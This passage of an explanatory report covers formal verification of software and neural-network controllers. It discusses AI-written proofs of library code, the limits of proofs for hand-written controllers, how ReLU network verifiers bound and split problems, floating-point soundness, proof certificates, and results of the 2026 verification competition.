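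Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote the proofs in collaboration with Theorem, a verification firm. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

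The proofs started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to find failures. Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into statements about all inputs. Each proof shows that, on any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer placed in the code). The proofs assume one thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor.

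This is closer to what Astrée proved about the A340 than to the seL4 result. A library that returned a wrong answer without crashing could pass, unless one of the assertions caught the mistake. The same project also included a stronger proof about zlib, a widely used data-compression program. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a proof that the Linux kernel's version follows the format's published specification.

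OpenNET also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. The proofs take about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, and one line of C usually becomes several instructions. The proofs are therefore no shorter than seL4's, so the saving comes from cheaper labour.

Google DeepMind followed in November with *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), which reports that AI agents wrote over three million lines of proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the Signal messaging app, down to machine instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library.

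Most computers that run such libraries do not use RISC-V processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to cover x86, the type found in most PCs and servers. Code for x86 can be much harder to verify, even for a simple task such as comparing two pieces of text. The RISC-V version of that task has 14 instructions and 4 branches, while the hand-optimised version for the project's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The x86 proof assumes one specific processor and does not rule out a crash during start-up.

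Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, objects to calling any software "formally verified" without naming the properties. The computer checks the proof, but people still have to judge the definitions and the model of the machine, and a mistake in either can make a valid proof worthless. This objection grows stronger as AI speeds up proof writing. When a proof took years, people had good reason to choose its statement carefully and reviewers had time to study it, but a model can produce hundreds of proofs in a few weeks, with no guarantee that the statements are chosen carefully or that reviewers have time to study them.

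None of these AI-written proofs concerns a controller. Control code should in some ways be easier to verify, because it often reads a small, fixed set of measurements and does a similar calculation each time. The method also applies to learned controllers, because the program that multiplies a frozen network's weights by its inputs is ordinary code, which an AI could prove free of crashes. Such a proof would not show that the controller chooses the right action, whether it is a network or a hand-written rule.

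### Where hand-written control resists proof

Loops often make controllers hard to verify. Many controllers smooth noisy sensor readings by keeping a running value x and replacing it at each step with 0.9x + u, where u is a new reading between −1 and 1. Starting from zero, x can reach 1 after one step, 1.9 after two and 2.71 after three. An analyser that follows the steps one by one will never finish, because the bound on x keeps growing towards 10.

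The solution is to guess a range that the loop cannot leave. If x lies between −11 and 11, the next value lies between −10.9 and 10.9, so x stays within the original range forever. Such a range is called an invariant, and finding one is often the creative part of a proof. It is easy for this filter, but for a controller with dozens of interdependent values, a separate range for each may not work, and the analyser may need a more complicated shape.

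Processors round most results, so a proof that uses exact real numbers may not hold for the program that runs on the machine. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. If a controller counted hundredths of a second this way, its clock would stop after about 47 hours. The filter's bound of 11 leaves a margin for rounding that a bound of exactly 10 would not.

Some hand-written controllers contain no explicit decision rule. In model predictive control, which is common in chemical plants, the program holds a model of the machine and an objective to minimise. At every step it searches for the best sequence of commands over the next few seconds, carries out the first command and then searches again. People wrote every line of the program, but a numerical search chooses the action, and how long it takes can depend on the situation. A proof has to show that the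 search finishes before the next decision is due and that the answer is good enough if the search stops early.

An engineer can sometimes replace the search with an explicit formula for each combination of limits that the solution might reach. A braking controller that plans ten steps ahead, with a maximum force, a minimum force and a minimum gap at each step, has 30 limits and so up to about a billion combinations. Most never occur, but someone has to work out which ones do. This controller may well be harder to verify than a small frozen network, although its designers used no training data.

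Large rule sets are also difficult because rules that are each correct alone can conflict. One rule might require a car to brake for an obstacle ahead, while another forbids hard braking when a lorry is close behind. A set of 100 rules has 4,950 pairs that could conflict, and many more groups of three. Over time, engineers may also no longer know why some rules are there, as happened with TCAS. Without that knowledge, it is hard to write a specification to prove the rules against.

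The problem is worse when several tasks run at once and share data. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three such tasks in more than five trillion. ANR, the French research funding agency, describes a successor to Astrée for programs of this type. Its developers tried it on 1.6 million lines of Airbus software, and after four years it could analyse the whole program, "albeit with many alarms". Astrée had analysed the A340 program, which came from the same industry, in under an hour and a half.

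Engineers also write adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings in use and so raise the same problem as a network that keeps learning.

### A correct program with a flawed requirement

Code can be proved correct and still fail to prevent an accident. On September 14, 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed in Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. The co-pilot and one passenger died.

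After touchdown, an A320 slows down partly with ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings and press the aircraft onto its wheels, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Using either in the air could be disastrous, so the designers wanted the software to block them until the aircraft was on the ground. They defined "on the ground" by sensor readings. The spoilers could rise only if both main landing-gear legs were carrying enough weight or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed weight on both legs.

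The crew expected a crosswind and landed with the aircraft tilted, so the right leg touched down about nine seconds before the left. During that time the wheels slid over the water without spinning up to the required speed. Neither condition for the spoilers was met, so the software correctly kept them down while the aircraft used up runway. Polish investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions in the changing wind, but they also found that the aircraft's design had limited its use of the available brakes.

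Engineers could have used Astrée to prove that this software had no run-time errors, and the B method to prove that it implemented the rule about weight and wheel speed exactly, but neither proof would have exposed the flaw. To find it, they would have had to verify a closed-loop property, such as stopping within the length of the runway, using a plant model that included a tilted landing on standing water. A network trained to reproduce the same rule would also have kept the spoilers down.

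## How a trained network is verified

The limit that Rice's theorem sets for programs in general does not apply to a frozen network without loops. Such a network performs the same fixed list of multiplications, additions and comparisons for every input, so a verifier can in principle check every path the calculation can take, though there may be far too many to check in practice.

### A finite number of linear cases

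Most network verifiers take a range for each input, which together form a box, and one or more linear inequalities that the outputs must satisfy. They then search for an input in the box whose outputs violate this requirement. For the learned brake described earlier, whose network scores braking, idling and accelerating, the box might cover speeds from 15 to 40 metres per second and gaps from 0 to 20 metres, and the requirement might be that braking gets the highest score.

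Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant. If z is positive, the unit is active and passes z on. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Fixing the state of every unit turns the whole network into one linear formula, and the inputs that produce those states are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A verifier can then use linear programming, a standard and fast method, to check whether any input satisfies the list and also breaks the requirement. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ combinations of states, so the problem is decidable, because a verifier that checks them all always reaches an answer.

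Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a network small enough to check by hand:

y = 0.07 + 0.24 ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84 ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97 ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

The network's function is hard to see from its weights. For the inputs 3 and 2 it returns 3.049, and for 4 and 9 it returns 9.026, so it seems to return roughly the larger number. Suppose the output must stay within 0.1 of the larger input whenever both inputs are between 0 and 10. The three units can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations. The first unit is never off in this range, which leaves four, and one of those occurs only when both inputs are zero, so three cases remain.

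| Inputs | Output minus the larger input | Range |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ is larger than x₁ | 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂ | −0.006 to 0.07 |
| x₁ is larger, and x₂ is more than about 9% of x₁ | 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂ | −0.006 to 0.07 |
| x₂ is less than about 9% of x₁ | 0.07 + 0.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ | 0.01 to 0.85 |

A linear formula takes its extreme values at the corners of its region, so a few sums are enough to check the requirement. The requirement fails because the network returns 10.853 for the inputs 10 and 0. The inputs that break the requirement make up less than 4 percent of the box, so twenty random tests would miss them nearly half the time.

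Bollig proves that a much wider range of questions about ReLU networks is decidable, including whether two networks always choose the same action. No procedure can answer that question for every pair of ordinary programs.

### Why the problem is still hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but finding one is difficult.

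The usual proof that verification is hard builds a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle consists of conditions such as "A or B or C must be true", and the network's inputs stand for true (1) and false (0). The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, so the sum of k such expressions is k only if the inputs meet all k conditions. Another pair of units checks that each input r is 0 or 1, because ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 is zero only for those values. Deciding whether any input can produce these outputs solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

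The ReLUs cause all of this difficulty. Without them, each unit would pass on its weighted sum, and solving a single linear program would answer the question in polynomial time. The proof also concerns the worst case, since it relies on networks that encode logic puzzles, which brake controllers are not trained to do.

Some networks use smooth units instead of ReLUs. A common one is tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The curve has no straight pieces, so the argument from finitely many linear cases fails. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), verification is decidable for networks with tanh and similar units if and only if there is a procedure that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked whether such a procedure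 exists, and Bollig lists the question as open.

This matters less in practice than it may seem. Suppose the output must not exceed 1. If its true maximum is 0.97, a verifier that keeps tightening its bounds will eventually get below 1. If the maximum is 1.03, a fine enough search will find a counterexample. Only a maximum of exactly 1 can keep the verifier running forever, and an engineer can avoid that by checking a slightly different limit.

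Loops are a more serious obstacle. A recurrent network feeds some of its results back in at the next step, which lets it use earlier inputs. Bollig proves that no procedure can decide, for every recurrent network, whether some sequence of inputs brings its output to one half or more. The question is undecidable because the sequence can be any length. If the length is limited to fifty steps, for example, the network can be unrolled into a larger one without loops, and the question is decidable again for ReLU units.

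### Bounds, worked by hand

Checking every combination is hopeless for a network of useful size, so verifiers work mainly with bounds, which are limits that a unit's value certainly respects. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The requirement is that y is at most 1. A person can see that y is the distance between the two inputs and that the requirement holds, but a verifier has to prove this bound from the network's weights.

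Interval arithmetic carries ranges through the network layer by layer, much as Astrée does through hand-written code. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The other ReLU has the same output range, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful here. The first unit reaches 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the other only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, so they can't both reach 1 at once. Tracking the ranges separately loses this constraint.

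One remedy is to split the problem by the sign of x₁ − x₂. If the difference is positive or zero, the second ReLU outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If it is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

The other remedy avoids splitting by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines, a technique called linear relaxation. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, the line that joins the two ends of its graph. Applying this to both units gives

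y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, which cannot happen in interval arithmetic. For any range from l to u with l < 0 < u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l).

A verifier also needs a line below the ReLU whenever a later layer subtracts that unit's output, and here it has a choice. Any line az with a slope a between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(z). The best slope depends on the rest of the network, as another small example shows:

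y = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1

The first unit is always active, so it contributes x + 1. Replacing ReLU(x) with ax gives y ≤ x + 1 − 2ax = 1 + (1 − 2a)x. The bound is 1 + x when a = 0 and 1 − x when a = 1, and both can reach 2. When a = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound is 1, the true maximum.

Current tools find such slopes by numerical optimisation. In this example, raising the slope from 0 to 0.1 lowers the bound from 2 to 1.8, and the optimiser uses that change to determine which direction to move the slope. In a real network, it adjusts thousands of slopes together. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the optimiser early makes the bound looser but keeps it valid.

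### Branch and bound

Relaxation alone often fails on deeper networks, because the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up from layer to layer. Verifiers then combine relaxation with splitting, an approach called branch and bound. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes it as a key technique that many tools share.

A run often begins with a quick search for a counterexample, which starts at a point in the box and moves the input step by step in the direction that brings the output closest to breaking the requirement. If the search finds nothing, the verifier computes a bound for the whole box. If that bound doesn't prove the requirement, the verifier picks a unit that could still be active or inactive and splits the problem into two subproblems, one for each state. It computes new bounds for both, discards any subproblem that now meets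 the requirement, and splits the rest again. The verifier has proved the requirement when no subproblems remain.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, does this on graphics processors. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β stands for a way of using the information gained from a split.

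Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of x. In the inactive case ReLU(x) is 0 and y = x + 1. Over the whole box this could still be 2, so the verifier has to use the fact that x is now at most 0. It could call a linear-programming solver, but that is slow when there are many subproblems. Instead, it adds a multiple of −x to the bound. Since −x is never negative in this case, the addition can only raise the bound, so the result stays valid:

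y ≤ x + 1 + β(−x), for any β of 0 or more

With β equal to 1, the bound is 1 for every x in the box. The tool adjusts the β values by the same kind of optimisation it uses for the slopes. It also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that rule out combinations of values the straight lines allow but the network cannot produce. A method the team added in 2025 removes parts of a subproblem it has already shown to be safe. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, this reduced problem size and running time by more than half in one application, verifying the stability of control systems.

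NeuralSAT, another current tool, uses a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. When a subproblem is impossible, it identifies which of the earlier choices conflict. For example, if the conflict comes only from unit 3 being active while unit 17 is inactive, it records that combination and never explores it again, whatever the states of the other units. Without this step, a verifier might run into the same conflict in thousands of branches.

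Reluplex, the tool from 2017, relied less on bounds. It extended the simplex algorithm, a linear programming method that starts from a trial solution and repairs it. Reluplex treated a unit's incoming sum and its output as separate numbers, so the trial solution could temporarily violate some ReLUs. It then repaired the violations one at a time, and split on a unit only after repairing it five times. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the network returns its input unchanged, and the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero, raises the output to 0.5, fixes each equation or ReLU that this upsets, and arrives at an input of 0.5 without splitting.

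For networks with few inputs, splitting the input box can work better than splitting on units. A verifier might cut a speed range of 15 to 40 metres per second in half and bound the network's output over each half. PyRAT, a French verifier, splits the input for smaller problems and splits on units in larger ReLU networks. Input splitting suits the many controllers that read only a handful of measurements, but not networks that read camera images with thousands of pixels.

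### Why 300 units rarely mean 2³⁰⁰ cases

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No computer could check them one by one, but most either cannot occur or do not matter.

Many units never change state inside the box. For example, with speed v from 15 to 40 and gap g from 0 to 20, a unit that computes v − 0.5g − 4 always has a sum between 1 and 36, so it is always active and the verifier can treat it as a linear formula. Each split then narrows the ranges of other units and fixes the states of some of them. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each and often found that after splitting on about 10 percent of the units, the states of all the others were determined.

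Thirty splits in a row could still produce a billion subproblems, but most branches end sooner. For the property that took longest in total, Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits to verify 41 networks, averaging about 37,000 splits and under three hours per network. It timed out on four other networks for the same property, so the exponential worst case can matter in practice.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex at the time. Katz and colleagues gave five of them eight simple questions with a limit of four hours each. Two solved none, and the best solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in about a minute and a half. The general solvers had no built-in way of handling ReLUs, and the strongest of them timed out whenever a question required splitting into cases.

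The difficulty of verifying a network depends as much on the size of the input box as on the size of the network. In a very small box, nearly every unit is fixed and interval arithmetic may be enough, but in a large box the same network can be too hard for every available tool to verify. A claim to have verified a network of a certain size therefore means little without the property and the input ranges.

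### What a counterexample proves

A counterexample is a list of input values. For one of the collision-avoidance networks, these are a distance, two angles and two speeds. Anyone can run the network on these values and see whether the requirement fails, without trusting the verifier that found them.

Even this simple check can go wrong when the output is close to the limit. Suppose the output must stay below 1, and the verifier finds an input for which it calculates an output of 1.000001. A different computer may add the same numbers in another order and get 0.999999. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that violated a requirement only when a small tolerance was allowed. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a property while another produced a counterexample to a looser version of it, and the rules counted both answers as correct.

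The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly inside the box, and the organisers run the network themselves in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not count the result against a tool that claimed a proof. The organisers admit that this makes the verdict reproducible but does not settle the right answer in such borderline cases.

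### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

A proof of safety has no comparable quick check, and it usually applies to an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds its results, as hand-written code does, and it does thousands of additions for each decision. The rounding error depends on the number format and the order of operations. Calculated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives 1 in both formats.

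In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested verifiers on networks built to behave normally under one numerical precision or order of addition and badly under another. None of the verifiers they tested was sound for the networks as deployed, including those that correctly bounded the exact calculation. Running a verifier with exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still analyse a different calculation from the one the machine runs.

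Ordinary training is unlikely to produce networks like these sabotaged ones by accident. Normal rounding errors are small, so an engineer who has a bound on them can allow for them by proving a stricter requirement, such as 0.99 where the limit is 1. Szász and colleagues point out that if the order of additions, the precision and the rounding are fixed and known, interval bounds that follow them exactly are sound for the deployed network. An embedded processor running one small network can often meet that condition, whereas in data centres the order of additions can vary between runs.

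Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, including the effects of rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight verifiers for ordinary software on 912 problems involving neural network code. In its basic configuration, ESBMC, a checker for C programs, answered 162 correctly and none incorrectly, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC, a similar tool, gave 371 correct answers but also 121 wrong ones. Tools built for hand-written code evidently cannot yet replace specialised network verifiers.

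The analysed network can also differ from the deployed one in cruder ways. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a standard file format and give that file to the verifier. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists what can change along the way, including how inputs are scaled, the order in which data are stored and how image edges are handled. If the brake's network expects speed in metres per second and the surrounding software supplies kilometres per hour, even a correct proof about the network does not show that the brake is safe.

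### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, and they have bugs. The bugs are hard to notice because nobody normally knows the right answer to a hard verification problem. Even if every tool reports that a property holds, they might all be wrong.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoided this difficulty by constructing test cases whose answers they could work out mathematically in advance. They found a programming error and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers. The annual competition has a similar test, SoundnessBench, in which every case has a hidden counterexample, so a tool that reports a proof has almost certainly made a mistake.

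The variety of tools makes such tests more important. One entrant in 2026, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when sampling and optimisation find no violation, and its developer describes these answers as unsound. Another, vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, came second. A good competition score is some evidence that a verifier works, but the competition is a form of testing and has the same limits as testing a brake.

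### Certificates that a small program can check

Verifying the verifier would be a huge task, and it would have to be repeated for each new version. It is easier to have the verifier produce a proof that a small, separate program can check. Language models that write proofs about ordinary code also rely on a separate checker.

For a proof by splitting, the certificate is a tree. Each branching point records which unit the verifier split on, and each end point contains a short argument that no counterexample exists there. The tree in the first worked example has one split and two end points. At the end point where x₁ is at least x₂, the facts are y = x₁ − x₂, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0. Adding them gives y ≤ 1. The certificate only has to list the weight of each fact in the sum, which here is 1 for all three.

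Such a list always exists because, by Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0 being less than −2. Finding the weights may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker also confirms that the splits cover every case.

The main drawback of these proofs is their size, since a proof with a million splits must include every one of them, along with many intermediate results. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) identify the intermediate results that the final argument uses and delete the rest. Their best method made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent. It increased the verifier's running time by 7 to 20 percent.

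The checker must also be trustworthy. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the checker built into Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, itself uses floating-point arithmetic, so it may make the same kind of error it is meant to catch. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement that its developers proved sound in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving properties of them.

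George and colleagues define the network, run it and check certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The certificate then refers to the same definition that produces the network's outputs, which removes the export step. Engineers can also choose whether that definition uses exact or rounded numbers. The proof does not cover the fast routines for graphics processors, so anyone who deploys a network with those routines still has to trust their code.

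## How far network proofs scale

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for network verifiers, began in 2020. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The results indicate what verifiers can do in seconds or minutes on one graphics card, which is less than they could do with much more time and hardware.

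### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues report on thirteen tools in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN won the main track, solving 3,164 of 3,373 cases (94 percent). Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no wrong answers, and PyRAT third with 2,679. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of six other tools, with NeuralSAT second. NeuralSAT fell to fourth in 2026, but would have come third if it had answered "unknown" in the 94 cases it got wrong.

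Easy cases slightly inflate the 94 percent figure. Nearly a third of the cases concern small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The winner solved all of these and 91 percent of the rest. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample and computes bounds but never splits, solved 46 percent.

The table gives the winner's results on eight of the 24 main benchmarks. Some time limits are averages.

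| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Limit per case | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | about 30 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
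| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A case counts as solved whether the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample, so a high share of solved cases does not mean that the networks behaved well. The winner solved 80 percent of the traffic-sign cases, all by finding counterexamples.

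Eight of the thirteen tools gave wrong answers, 1,135 in all. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, gave 955 of them, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. Bad counterexamples do little harm because they are easy to catch. False proofs are much worse, but the organisers' totals combine the two. The winner's only error came on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples.

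Two accepted answers can also conflict. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 cases, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so in at least one case the organisers accepted both a proof and a counterexample. The likely cause is the rounding tolerance that the rules allow.

Progress is clearest on the ACAS Xu networks, where some of the original verification runs took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds. Proving a property of a single decision is now routine for a frozen network of this size.

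### Why parameter count misleads

VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the small vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 case and only 62 percent of the transformer cases. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 VGG16 properties but none of the 68 properties that other tools proved for the drone benchmark, whose network has only 275 parameters.

Undecided units, which could be either active or inactive within the input box, cause much of the difficulty. Their number depends on how far each unit's sum can move. Suppose a unit's weights are all 0.1 or −0.1, its sum is 1 for the original input, and each input may change by 0.01. With 5 inputs, the sum can move by at most 0.005, so the unit stays active. With 3,072 inputs, as in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the sum can move by up to about 3.1, so the unit is undecided. In a smaller box, where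 each input may change by only 0.003, the sum can move by up to about 0.9, and the unit is certainly active again.

Controllers that read a few measurements can therefore be verified over much larger boxes than image networks can. In one benchmark of control tasks with two to six inputs, the box covers the whole bounded range of states in which the property has to hold, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 cases. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and many of their weights are zero. The winner solved all 32, typically in seconds.

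Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in difficulty. If z always lies between 1 and 5, ReLU(z) is simply z, and a verifier has nothing to split on. But z also equals

3 + ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z)

and both of these units can switch on or off. ReluSplitter, a program that generates hard test cases, works on this principle: it turns decided units into undecided ones and leaves the network's outputs unchanged. On a benchmark of 120 original and rewritten cases, α,β-CROWN still solved everything, but PyRAT solved 78 percent and another tool, NNV, 48 percent.

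The kind of arithmetic a network uses also affects how far proofs scale. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, linear bounds on their product are loose, and they get looser with each layer. The competition's transformers are deliberately shallow and narrow, with two or three layers.

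One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, in about a second each. This result needs confirmation. The benchmark's designers had removed the pictures for which a thorough search found a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof would probably not be penalized. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 cases.

### A huge network with a narrow proof

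Some of the VGG16 properties allow a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 colour values. The single-pixel properties are far easier to verify than the network's size suggests. Each unit in VGG16's first layer takes input from a patch of three by three pixels, so one pixel affects at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million units, and the rest keep the values they had for the original picture. The change can spread to more of the network in later layers.

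α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties in under half a minute each and needed about 18 minutes for each of the other three. The slow ones are probably those that let many pixels change.

A single-pixel proof shows that no permitted change to one pixel of a particular photograph alters the network's answer. It gives no guarantee about any other photograph. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 in an hour. Checking one such property for every picture would take more than eleven days at nine seconds each, the fastest time in this benchmark, and the results would apply only to pictures already taken.

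### Training a network to be verifiable

Engineers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. In adversarial training, a program searches for a small change to each training picture that fools the network, then trains the network on the changed picture. The resulting networks resist attacks well, but verifiers can seldom prove that they do. Certified training instead uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's outputs over all permitted changes, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst outcome within those bounds.

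Suppose a training picture shows a clear road, and interval arithmetic puts the score for "clear" between 2 and 5 and the score for "blocked" between 1 and 4. In the worst case, "clear" scores 2 and "blocked" scores 4, so certified training treats the picture as an error, even if "clear" beats "blocked" for every permitted change to the picture. It keeps adjusting the weights until the ranges no longer overlap. Narrower ranges generally mean that the network responds less to small differences between pictures. The network needs some of those differences to classify pictures correctly, so it loses accuracy.

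Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured this loss with pairs of networks with identical structure. They trained the first network in each pair, the teacher, adversarially. They trained the second, the student, to match the teacher's answers even on attacked pictures and to keep its own interval bounds on the side of the correct answer. In the table, a change of 2/255 means every colour value may move by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

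| Pictures and permitted change | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student correct with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 of full brightness | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes), 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

The share of pictures with a proof was about zero for the teacher networks. The researchers tried the first ten pictures in each setting, allowing 1,000 seconds per picture, and verified none.

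The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the task. It is about half a percentage point on handwritten digits and 7 to 20 points on photographs. These figures understate the full loss because they use adversarially trained networks as the baseline, and those are usually less accurate than ordinarily trained ones.

A faster verifier would hardly improve the 8/255 result. The student network misclassifies 46 percent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures without any attack, and a standard set of attacks fools it on another 17 percent. That leaves about 37 percent, and α,β-CROWN verified all but one percentage point of it. In a network trained this way, the network's own errors limit the guarantee much more than the proof method does.

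Better tuning can reduce the loss of accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) automatically searched the settings of several existing methods and often beat the published results. Kaulen also supplied networks for the 2026 competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, one of them reaches 83.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with proofs for 66.0 percent of the pictures, both higher than the student's figures. At 8/255, a similar network reaches 57.2 percent accuracy, with proofs for 35.5 percent. Compared with the teachers in the table, these networks are less accurate by roughly 5 points at 2/255 and 16 points at 8/255.

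Even these numbers may be slightly inflated. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers in this field commonly choose their settings based on results on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the trade-off between accuracy and proof was worse every time. They also found only marginal gains at larger changes since interval-based training began.

The same experiments suggest that when a verifier can settle a picture at all, it usually does so quickly. Verifying one method's best CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and did not change which networks offered the best trade-offs.

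### No formula for a clear runway

A controller that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway should steer correctly for every picture the camera could take of a clear taxiway. An engineer can define correct steering as a range of angles for each position, but there is no formula for the set of pictures. That set would have to include pictures with wet asphalt, low sun, worn paint and tyre marks, and exclude those with a baggage cart on the taxiway.

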